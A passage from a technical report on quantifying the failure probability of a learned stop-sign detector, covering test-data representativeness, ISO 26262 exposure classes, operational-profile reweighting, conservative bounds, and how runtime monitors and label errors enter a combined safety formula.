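The true distance may also be larger, since the test scenarios deliberately include too many difficult conditions. The published values are consistent with a calculation that also uses the test scenario counts as the observations of real driving, mixed with a little prior belief. If the test scenarios were compared with the prior belief alone, D would be about 0.37. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that both mixes often come from the same limited data, which can conceal shared biases. An assessor should ask where the figures for real driving came from before looking at the distance.

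*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so tests should at least cover all the essential ones. Even that takes a lot of data. Ten factors with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, so 100,000 images would average fewer than two per combination.

A truly random sample offers some protection against conditions missing from the test set. If 100,000 independent images include no snow, then snow makes up less than 1 in 10,000 encounters at 99.99% confidence, and would add less than 0.0001 to the failure probability even if the component failed every time. This bound doesn't apply to a test set photographed in summer, because it isn't a random sample of encounters.

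### What the MLEAP project tried

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, partly to find out how developers could show that data are complete and representative. The MLEAP Consortium, made up of an Airbus subsidiary, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, published its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, in 2024. The consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control radio, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

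One method compares a dataset with published statistics about the population it should represent. For a collection of weed photographs, the testers divided the 4 plant families in the data by the 48 in a survey of European weeds and got 0.08, which they judged inadequate. The ratio is crude because it counts rare and common families equally, and four families could include most of the weeds in a particular field.

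In the radio recordings, women spoke in 5.6% of those by pilots, close to their share of about 5% among pilots worldwide, and in 49.5% of those by controllers, against a reference value of 20%. The testers found no suitable reference for accents, although accents are one of the main difficulties in transcribing speech. The method thus worked for traits with existing population figures, which weren't necessarily the traits that created the risk. It also set no thresholds, so the testers had to decide for themselves what was adequate. They stress that they aren't experts in weeds or forensics, and that their verdicts illustrate the method and don't rate the datasets.

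Their remedy for the weed photographs was to narrow the scope to the plants that the collection represents well. This requires no new data, but the developer then has to count every other plant as out of scope.

None of the tools the MLEAP Consortium tried measured completeness or representativeness separately from other properties of the data, and experts had to interpret all of the results. Methods were reasonably developed for classification tasks but much less so for transcription. The consortium also describes a conflict between completeness and representativeness. Developers have to add rare cases so that the component can learn them, but each addition moves the data further from the real mix. For testing, they can avoid this conflict by keeping a random set to estimate the failure rate and a separate set to test rare conditions.

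EASA's plans have since become more specific. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the agency expects to define representative data as data sampled according to a prescribed distribution, and to accept statistical tests of how well the data match that distribution. The results of such tests depend heavily on sample size. If the prescribed share of rain is 20%, a set of 30 images with only 3 in rain would pass a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, while a set of 100,000 images with 20.5% in rain would fail. The paper also investigates measures of the size of the mismatch, which suit a safety case better than a pass-or-fail result.

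### What still has no accepted measure

There is no accepted measure of how representative a set of images is as a whole. All the methods above work on a list of conditions that someone has chosen. If faded paint makes stop signs hard to recognise but is not on the list, the distance can be zero even when the test set contains only new signs. There is also no agreed maximum distance, no agreed rule for when two images count as independent, and no standard way to quantify the effect of developers repeatedly seeing the test results.

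*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* offers an explanation for the difference between labels and representativeness. It adopts Dow's 2012 requirement that a probability is measurable only if people know the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. Labels nearly meet this requirement, because the possible answers are few and someone can look at the image again. Street conditions don't meet it, so an engineer can calculate a distance for the conditions on the list but has to argue in words that the list is long enough.

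## Operational exposure: from classes of frequency to measured rates

Once engineers have a list of conditions, they need to know how often the component will encounter each one. Safety documents for cars usually give this frequency as a class, such as "medium exposure". A class helps engineers decide how carefully to develop a system, but they can't multiply it by a failure rate.

### Exposure as a class

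The classes come from ISO 26262, the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. The standard defines exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous if a particular failure happens at the same time. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) describes predicting exposure accurately as one of the harder tasks in applying the standard. The relevant part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision.

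Engineers rate exposure from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent), severity from S0 to S3, and controllability, the chance that people can still avoid the harm, up to C3. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers add the three digits if no rating is zero. A sum of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest safety requirements, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower sums give no level. If a driverless car ignores a stop sign, someone may die (S3) and nobody on board can intervene (C3), so exposure alone decides the level, which is D for E4 and C for E3.

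The class is based partly on judgement and partly on statistics. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the German car industry association gathered data on typical driving situations and published a catalogue that assigns each one a class. Converting the data into classes therefore discarded the underlying numbers.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 such hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about cars that deliver unintended drive force. Two safety engineers reviewed each case after training on common conventions, and agreed on about 90% of the entries. That agreement is good, but two people can agree on a class without either having counted how often the situation occurs. Nine language models, each given three worked examples, did poorly on the exposure class, with the best scoring 0.318 on a measure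 where 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a description of the scene is not enough to determine the class.

A single class can also include situations whose frequencies differ by a factor of ten. Suppose E3 covers situations that take up between 1% and 10% of driving. If a component fails in 1 of 100 uses in an E3 situation, that situation adds between 0.0001 and 0.001 to the overall failure probability, which is between a twentieth and a half of the stop-sign target of 0.002.

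The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the situations. Night driving at 30% is E4, but if they split it into five kinds of night driving at 6% each, every kind is E3 and the level drops from D to C. Summing the probabilities avoids this because the total is the same however they divide the night.

Frequency classes are still useful early in development. Engineers assign them before anyone knows how often the component fails, and a rough scale is enough to decide how strict the development process should be. Relying on a class is a problem if it is still the only statement about exposure in the finished safety case.

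Later standards and proposals have done little to change this. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, so it applies to a learned component that misses a sign while working as designed. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) write in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard's first evaluation of risk leaves out exposure, which they consider a step backwards. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supporting the controllability class with measurements but keeps exposure as a class.

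### A test at 10% night and a fleet at 30%

In the earlier example, whether the claim was true depended on the share of rain. A component can therefore pass its test and still fail in use if the mix of conditions differs between the two.

Let the stop-sign component miss 1 sign in 1,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night, and assume that both rates are known exactly. If 10% of the test images show night scenes, the failure probability is

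0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019,

which meets the target of 0.002. (With only 100,000 images, 0.0019 would be too close to the target to pass at 99.99% confidence.) A delivery fleet that meets 30% of its stop signs at night has

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0037,

almost twice the target, with the same component and the same test report. The claim holds up to a night share of about 11%. With the class limits assumed above, a fleet just under that share and one at 30% would both be E4.

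If the testers recorded which images show night scenes, they can correct this without a new test by keeping the two miss rates and replacing the weights. If the report contains only the overall figure of 0.0019, no one can adjust it for another fleet.

Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the few night images now count for more. With 90,000 day images and 10,000 night images, the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 39,000 images in the right proportions. Reweighting also can't correct for conditions missing from the list, such as unlit country roads.

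The developer can also use the separate rates to see what to improve. For the fleet with 30% night driving to meet the target, the night miss rate must fall from 0.01 to about 0.0043. Improving only the day rate is not enough, because night misses alone contribute 0.003 to the overall rate.

### From misses per sign to dangerous misses per hour

A limit for the whole car is usually a rate per hour, so engineers have to multiply the probability per sign by the number of stop signs the car meets in an hour and by the share of those encounters in which crossing traffic is present. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be expressed as a number of occurrences per hour, which is needed for events such as meeting a stop sign, or as a share of driving time, which fits conditions that last for hours, such as darkness.

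The table applies this to the delivery fleet, using invented traffic figures. The car meets four stop signs per hour, and there is less crossing traffic at night.

| | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs per hour | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Probability of a miss | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| Share with crossing traffic | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.076 |
| Misses with crossing traffic, per hour | 0.00028 | 0.00024 | 0.00052 |

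The fleet has one dangerous miss in about 1,900 hours of driving. At the test set's night share of 10%, the rate would be 0.00044 per hour. The fleet's failure probability per sign is nearly double the test result, but its rate of dangerous misses is only 18% higher, because most of the additional misses happen at empty junctions.

Engineers have to multiply the figures within each situation first and then add the results. Multiplying the three overall figures instead gives 4 × 0.0037 × 0.076 = 0.0011, more than twice the correct rate. It can also underestimate the rate. In a winter rush hour, for example, junctions are dark and busy at once. If crossing traffic were present at 20% of night encounters and 5% of day encounters, the correct rate would be 0.0025 per hour, but the overall figures would give only 0.0014.

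An example in an annex to ISO 21448 has this weakness. It starts with a tolerable rate of harm and works back to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, such as driving past a stop sign:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(dangerous situation) × P(harm not avoided) × P(harm severe).

Putze and colleagues object that the later probabilities should depend on everything that came before, and that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour in one situation. Their replacement multiplies the conditional probabilities for each known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, then adds up the products. In the stop-sign case, darkness is a triggering condition, driving on is the hazardous behaviour, and a crossing vehicle turns it into a hazardous event. The sum is an upper bound because some combinations may overlap, and it covers only combinations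 that somebody has identified.

### Estimating exposure from driving data

To fill in such a table, engineers need records of ordinary driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes extracting scenarios from data that vehicles upload continuously over many kilometres. Continuous recording is important because a collection of interesting clips may show a thousand near misses at stop signs but not how many uneventful stops there were in between. The paper then estimates risk by multiplying crash probability, consequences and exposure for each scenario and adding the results across the whole intended scope.

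De Gelder and colleagues made such an estimate in 2021. As Putze and colleagues describe it, experienced drivers followed a prescribed route, and the recordings showed how often each class of scenario occurred. Simulations supplied severity and controllability, and included two triggering conditions but not the probability of encountering them. The exposure figures are also specific to that route, and a route with more junctions would have given different ones.

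*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that engineers need to know both how often a triggering condition occurs and how often a vehicle is exposed to a scenario in which the hazard can cause harm. Fleet records may show when and where a car drove, but not whether low sun was shining into the camera at a junction. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that crash data, weather records and road maintenance reports would all need a new kind of analysis to supply such probabilities. Triggering conditions such as rain and poor light also depend on one another.

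Putze and colleagues add that exposure depends on the automated system itself. In their example, a truck may drop sheets of ice onto the road. A car that prefers motorways, or that is allowed to drive itself only in traffic jams, will be behind a truck more often than the average car. Similarly, a car whose route planner favours main roads will meet fewer stop signs than a human driver making the same trip.

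Once automated cars are in service, their logs can replace records from ordinary cars if the logs are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to log a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each decision counts as one observation, however many camera frames went into it. Its record includes the software version and the conditions, so an assessor can select one operational slice, such as dry urban daytime driving at signalled junctions between 10 and 15 metres per second. The paper's example slice contains 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones.

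Salako and Muhammad's main result is that assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if a log records a failure but not which of these two kinds it was. Developers therefore need to decide before release what the cars will record, because an assessor can't recover that detail later.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Day and night are categories that people chose. The software engineer Musa's original operational profile used a program's "run types" as categories and gave each a probability, according to *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015). A camera image has no obvious run type, so Dong and colleagues derive much smaller categories from the inputs themselves.

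They demonstrate their method on points in a square, which a component must sort into two classes. The calculation has four steps:

1. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. Each cell is smaller than the estimated distance between points of different classes, so all points in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. They estimate how often an input falls into each cell. Kernel density estimation places a small hump of probability on every recorded point and adds up the humps.
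3. They estimate the failure probability in each cell by drawing random points from it and counting wrong answers. If a cell contains recorded points of both classes, they cautiously set its failure probability to 1.
4. They multiply each cell's failure probability λᵢ by its share of use Opᵢ and add up the products, λ = Σ λᵢ · Opᵢ.

The fourth step also carries the uncertainty forward. Writing E for an estimate and V for its variance, each cell contributes

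E[λᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] · V[Opᵢ].

The first term comes from uncertainty about exposure, the second from uncertainty about the failure probability, and the third from both together. Separating these terms is useful even with categories as coarse as day and night. Suppose the night share is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the night miss rate of 0.01 is estimated from 10,000 images. The first term is then nearly three times the second, so the developer would gain more from better fleet records than from more night images. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty in this example because it treats the shares as independent, although they must add up to 1.

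Images have too many dimensions for such a grid. With 250 divisions per dimension, even eight dimensions would give about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ cells. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and evaluate only a sample of cells around recorded images. The table compares their estimates with the ordinary test error. Adversarial training means training on images altered to provoke mistakes.

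| Data | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, first example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Points, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Points, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.0005 |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.0002 |
| Small photographs, normal training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

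Weighting all cells equally in the first example would give 0.0030 instead of 0.0049, because it would understate how many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where the component makes most of its mistakes.

The differences between the columns are harder to accept. For the normally trained digit component, the estimate is about 50 times lower than the test error, so quoting it in a safety case would mean disregarding errors that testers had seen. Dong and colleagues argue that their estimate is more informative than test error because it also covers slightly altered inputs. However, it probably relies mostly on images the component had already learned, because the sample of 70,000 cells is as large as the whole collection of digits, of which 60,000 are training images.

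Cells with no recorded points are another likely cause. Dong and colleagues treat the component's majority answer in such a cell as correct, so if the component gets the whole cell wrong, the method records no failures there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the component performs very badly.

The uncertainty figures also need checking. For the first example, Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. That variance implies a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at about 0.0088. The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

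Their case studies are closer to real use. A simulated underwater robot had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, from images that the method compressed from 196,608 numbers to eight. The robot met all regions of the input space about equally often, so the profile made little difference. A wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs, including stop signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision on stop signs in the test from 0.99 to 0.79, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. The third study covered a tool with only 11 inputs that predicts how severe Covid-19 will be in cancer patients, and there the method agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples.

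Dong and colleagues list the problems that remain: learning a profile in many dimensions from sparse data, finding the correct answer for unlabelled inputs, knowing how inputs are distributed within a cell, and finding rare failures with reasonable effort. They expect self-driving cars to be easier because so much driving data exists, and estimating the profile does not require labelled images. For a camera, though, a short list of conditions that people can name and test separately seems easier to defend than thousands of cells.

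### When the profile is uncertain

A manufacturer rarely knows the exact night share before release but may be able to give a range. If the share lies between 10% and 40%, the failure probability lies between 0.0019 and 0.0046, and a cautious manufacturer uses the higher figure in the safety case. If the manufacturer knows nothing about the share, it has to use the night miss rate of 0.01 for all driving.

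To find the highest overall miss rate across several situations, an engineer gives each situation its smallest possible share of encounters, then assigns the remainder to the situations with the highest miss rates first, up to their limits. Suppose the miss rate is 0.001 on dry days, 0.003 on wet days and 0.01 at night. Dry days make up 50% to 80% of encounters, and the other two make up 10% to 30% each. The worst mix is 50% dry days, 20% wet days and 30% night, which gives an overall miss rate of 0.0041.

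This treats the miss rates as known. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a bound for a test without failures that accounts for uncertainty in the rates when the mix in the test differs from the mix in use. Its main application is nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor after any of several kinds of incident. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers simulated 5,000 such incidents to support a failure probability of 0.001.

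If pᵢ is the share of situation i in use and nᵢ the number of tests in it, the upper bound on the failure probability is

max(pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. The maximum picks out the situation with the fewest tests relative to its use, because a hidden fault there could do the most damage without having shown up. When the two mixes match, the formula gives the usual result for a test without failures.

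In the stop-sign example, 4,601 images without a miss supported the target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. If about 460 of them show night scenes and the fleet's night share is 30%, the bound triples to about 0.006. Adding about 920 night images, also without a miss, would bring the bound back to about 0.002.

The bound on the probability of failure is most sensitive to changes in how often rare situations occur. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 tests without failure across five situations, one of which has only 6 tests. If the situations occur in the same proportions in use as in testing, the bound is about 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the rare situation makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the formula gives a bound of 0.051, while an exact calculation gives 0.040. Another 300 tests of that situation alone would reduce the bound to 0.0022. With 300 more tests of every situation,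 the original bound would hold for any shift of up to ten percentage points in a situation's share.

The profile may also change after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring the profile during use and recalculating the risk whenever the profile shifts. Developers can then run new tests until the risk is back at its previous level, or keep lowering it with a fixed number of additional tests. For day and night, monitoring requires little more than a clock and a record of each stop sign. The manufacturer in the example could set an alarm just below a night share of 11% to learn that the claim was about to fail without waiting for a missed sign.

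## Combining the factors in one calculation, and what leaving one out hides

Wrong labels, trips abroad and night driving can all make the stop-sign component fail more often than its test result suggests. A runtime monitor has the opposite effect, since a miss it flags doesn't count against the component. The GPS check from the scope calculation is one such monitor, but it doesn't help when the component misses an ordinary German sign in heavy rain. To catch that miss, the car needs a monitor that works inside the intended scope.

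### A monitor built from a decision tree

One candidate is the uncertainty wrapper, a program that surrounds the learned model and estimates how likely its current answer is to be wrong. It treats the model as a black box. From the description by Gerber and colleagues, engineers build one in four steps:

1. They list quality factors that make an input harder, such as rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one, for example with a rain sensor.
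2. They run the model on a set of images and record whether each answer is right.
3. An algorithm turns these records into a decision tree. Each branch splits the images by one factor, so that images with similar error rates end up in the same leaf.
4. The engineers sort new, representative images into the leaves, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper bound on its error probability at a chosen confidence level.

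During a drive, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current image and returns that leaf's bound. If the bound is above a threshold, the car gets a warning.

Suppose a tree for stop signs has only two leaves. Of 100,000 images, 5,000 show heavy rain or come from a dirty lens and go in the first leaf. The component misses the sign in 85 of these, and in 115 of the 95,000 images in the second leaf. At 99.99% confidence, the upper bounds on the miss rate are about 0.025 for the first leaf and 0.0017 for the second. With a threshold of 0.002, the car gets a warning for every image in the first leaf. These warnings cover 85 of the 200 misses, but the other 4,915 are for signs that the component recognised.

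A tree this simple is easy for an expert to check, but its estimates can jump. A pedestrian 15.1 metres away may fall into a different leaf from one 14.9 metres away, with a much higher uncertainty. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians. All five understated the error rate far more than the plain tree, which hardly ever did so. The jumps therefore seem acceptable in a safety case.

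Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested an uncertainty wrapper on images of German traffic signs. They added rain, darkness, dirt and six other defects to the images, in combinations drawn from weather records and street maps. The model misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images taken as the car approached a sign reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could bound the error probability at 0.0072 with 99.9% confidence.

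A result of 0.0072 is good for a model that errs so often, but it is still more than three times the stop-sign target. The calibration images also came from only 392 recorded series, each reused 28 times with different conditions, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of images from separate series would.

The number of images in a leaf also limits how low its error bound can be. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf, but even with no errors, 200 images support an upper bound no lower than about 0.034 at 99.9% confidence. A bound of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence would need about 4,600 images without an error. Separating easier images from harder ones can therefore take far less data than showing that the easier ones are safe enough.

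The method also works outside driving. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for models that identify types of blood cells, with bounds at 99% confidence. They left out the scope check because all the samples were from the intended scope. The 2.3 million calibration measurements came from just 33 healthy donors, so the bounds may not hold for patients whose blood looks different.

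### What the warnings cost

A monitor that rejects every input catches every error, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that account for both. In their simplest form, the safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the monitor catches an error, the residual hazard is the share on which it lets an error through, and the availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct answer. The first two add up to the component's error rate without a monitor.

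*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) applies these measures to a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The model was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. Of the three monitors, one checked whether the aircraft was inside the intended approach path, one looked for unusual image properties such as brightness, and one looked for unusual values inside the neural network.

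Together the monitors caught errors on 9.7% of the images, or about half of all errors. They also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of the images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

Tested separately, the three monitors caught errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of the images, a total of 12.7%. Dario and colleagues describe the combined gain as nearly matching this sum, but adding the gains in a safety case would understate the residual hazard as 7.5%, when the measured figure was 10.5%. The monitors catch some of the same errors, and only a test of all three together shows how much they overlap.

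### From 85 flagged misses to a bound of 0.30

In the example by Kläs and colleagues, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. Another sample might have given a lower share, so the calculation needs a lower bound on the share flagged, just as it needs an upper bound on a failure rate. At 99.99% confidence, that lower bound is about 30%.

The gap between 0.425 and 0.30 depends on the number of misses, not the number of images. If a better component missed only 20 signs and the monitor flagged 8 of them, the lower bound would be about 0.08. Because a better component misses fewer signs, testers need more images to show that the monitor works.

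### The full formula

The calculation now needs two detection rates, so d and r have new meanings from here on. d is the share of misses inside the scope that the monitor flags, and r is the share of uses outside the scope that a check such as the GPS comparison catches. As before, p is the probability of a miss inside the scope, and q is the share of stop-sign images that come from outside it.

An unflagged miss can happen in two ways. The car is inside the scope with probability 1 − q, the component misses the sign with probability p, and the monitor stays silent with probability 1 − d. Or the car is outside the scope with probability q, where the worst-case rule assumes a miss, and the check fails to notice with probability 1 − r. The bound is therefore

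p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − r).

To stay on the safe side, engineers enter upper bounds for p and q and lower bounds for d and r. For a target T, the highest p that the test may leave open is

p ≤ (T − q(1 − r)) / ((1 − q)(1 − d)).

Kläs and colleagues write the first part of the bound as p(1 − q − d). This subtracts flagged misses as if the car never left the scope, so the result is too low by pqd. In the example, that is less than 4 in 10 million, which is negligible in practice. But their formula works only if d is no larger than 1 − q, as they state. With a perfect monitor, it would give a negative probability for misses inside the scope.

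### Adding the terms one at a time

The table shows how the limit on the test for T = 0.002 changes as engineers add each term. The last two columns include label errors at a rate of f = 0.001.

| Terms in the calculation | Limit with correct labels | With label errors, as published | With label errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope added (q = 0.0005) | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
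| Monitor inside the scope added (d = 0.30) | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| GPS check added (r = 0.495) | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

If the labels are correct, the two safeguards more than offset the added risk from trips outside the scope. The test does not have to rule out a failure probability of 0.0025, even though this is above the target, because the monitor will flag some of the misses.

The published figures for label errors are too generous once the calculation includes the monitor. Kläs and colleagues subtract 0.001 from each limit in the first column, which assumes that the monitor flags 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels, just as it does for other misses. But testers measured that rate on 200 misses that the test had recorded. A miss hidden by a wrong label appears in the test as a correct answer, so it was not among those 200.

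Without that unearned credit, the bound becomes

(1 − q)(p(1 − d) + f) + q(1 − r),

where p is now the failure probability according to the labels. The limit falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0007 with the monitor alone, and from 0.0015 to about 0.0011 with both safeguards. In a test of 100,000 images, the second correction reduces the permitted number of misses from about 105 to about 70.

The monitor may do well on hidden misses. If heavy snow causes both an annotator and the component to overlook a sign, a wrapper that measures snowfall could still flag the image. The developer can justify crediting the monitor for such detections by running it on hidden misses found in a label audit. If it flags eight out of eight, that supports a detection rate of just over 0.30 at 99.99% confidence, provided the eight are a random sample of the hidden misses.

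### Counting only the unflagged misses

Testers can often avoid estimating d by running the component and the monitor together on the same test images and counting only the misses for which the monitor gave no warning.

This can decide whether the claim holds. With correct labels, a component that misses 200 of 100,000 signs has an upper bound on p of about 0.00258, slightly above the limit of 0.0025. With this bound and d = 0.30, the full formula gives about 0.0021, so the claim narrowly fails. But 85 of those misses had a warning, and the upper bound for the other 115 is about 0.0016. Including the undetected trips outside the scope, the total is about 0.0019, so the claim holds.

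Both results come from the same test, but the separate calculation is more pessimistic because it allows for bad luck twice, once in the number of misses and once in the share that the monitor flagged. Estimating d separately is still useful if the test images lack something the monitor needs, such as readings from the rain sensor, or if the developer wants to know what the monitor contributes.

### When one term changes another

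The product p(1 − d) is exact as long as testers measure d on images that the component missed, even if the component and the monitor do not fail independently. If they measured d on other difficult images, the product could be wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the study by Groß and colleagues, for example, multiplying ten uncertainties of 0.08, one for each image of a sign, gives about 1 in 100 billion, but the majority vote after ten images was wrong in 3.69% of cases.

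Littlewood and Rushby find one situation in which multiplication is safe. If a backup is so simple that it may have no design faults, multiplying the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the backup has any fault gives a cautious upper bound on the probability that both fail. A short program that compares a position with a border might qualify, apart from failures of the GPS signal. A monitor with a learned decision tree probably wouldn't, since nobody expects it to catch every miss.

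Operational exposure affects both p and d. Take the component that misses 1 sign in 1,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night, and suppose the monitor flags 60% of the day misses but only 20% of the night misses. In a test with 10% night images, it flags 39% of all misses. In a fleet that meets 30% of its signs at night, it flags 28%. Someone who corrected p for the fleet but kept d at 39% would expect 226 unflagged misses per 100,000 signs instead of 268. As with crossing traffic, engineers have to multiply within each situation before they add:

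(1 − q)(Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − dᵢ) + f) + q(1 − r),

where wᵢ is the share of in-scope encounters that belong to situation i.

Retraining can also change d, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose developers fix 80 of the 200 misses, all of them in heavy rain, where the monitor gave most of its warnings. The retrained component misses 120 signs and the monitor flags 5 of them, leaving 115 without a warning. A safety case that combined the new miss rate with the old d of 0.30 would report a total of about 0.0014 instead of 0.0019.

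Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that training a driving program further can reduce the share of crashes its safety monitor prevents. They simulated a car with a learned driving program and a separate monitor that braked in an emergency. In ordinary traffic, further training reduced the crash rate without the monitor from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, and the car with its monitor crashed slightly more often than before. Across four levels of traffic, assuming that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes after further training would have understated the crash rate with the monitor by 39%. The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of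 how common it is.

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a robot arm trained to place a cube in a tray. An AI model, which stayed unchanged during training, judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of the failures in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor without training, and 50.0% with training. After training, a larger share of the failures had the cube hanging below the tray's rim, where the camera couldn't see the gap underneath.

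The robot still became safer overall, since such undetected failures fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the old acceptance rate would have given an estimate of about 0.5%. Both experiments suggest that a safety case should include retesting the component and the monitor together after every retraining.

### How much confidence the total deserves

If the calculation uses three bounds, for p, q and d, each at 99.99% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 repeated tests would give one or more wrong bounds. The total therefore holds with at least 99.97% confidence, whether or not the errors in the bounds are related. Adding bounds for f and r at the same confidence would reduce this to 99.95%.

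A developer who needs 99.99% confidence in the total can raise the confidence in each of the three bounds to about 99.997%. This only lowers the number of misses allowed in the basic test of 100,000 images from 148 to about 145, and the lower bound on d from 0.30 to about 0.29.

The weakest bound matters much more. If q is an expert estimate that warrants only 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the total is just under 95%, no matter how large the test was.

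### Terms and claims

Each term in the formula corresponds to a claim that someone can support or dispute. The table adapts the structure that Kläs and colleagues propose and adds a row for exposure.

| Claim | Term | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The component's target follows from the car's target | T | Fault tree |
| The component misses few signs inside the scope | p | Final test |
| The car rarely meets a stop sign outside the scope | q | Fleet records and expert estimates |
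| The monitor flags enough of the misses | d | Results on the missed images |
| The car notices when it leaves the scope | r | Position data and trial drives |
| Few wrong labels hide a miss | f | Label audit |
| The mix of situations matches real use | wᵢ | Driving records |

The formula is the argument that connects these claims to the main one. For the first row, Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a HAZOP, a structured search for ways a system could deviate from its intended behaviour, and building the fault tree from its results. Kläs and colleagues put data quality under the claims that rely on test data, because faulty labels can distort the estimates of both d and p. Claims that test data are unseen and representative also belong there, even if nobody has quantified them.

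An assessor who disputes a number can replace it and repeat the calculation. The safety case should state which versions of the component and monitor the numbers apply to, since p and d are valid only for that pair.

### What happens when a term is missing

Suppose a test supports p = 0.001 and the other values are as above, including the label errors. The full calculation gives about 195 unflagged misses per 100,000 stop signs, just below the limit of 200. The next table shows the result if one input changes or is missing.

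| Input | Value | Result if halved | Result if doubled | Result if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in the test, p | 0.001 | 160 | 265 | – |
| Label errors, f | 0.001 | 145 | 295 | 95 |
| Share outside the scope, q | 0.0005 | 183 | 220 | 170 |
| Monitor's detection rate, d | 0.30 | 210 | 165 | 225 |
| Detection rate outside the scope, r | 0.495 | 208 | 170 | 220 |

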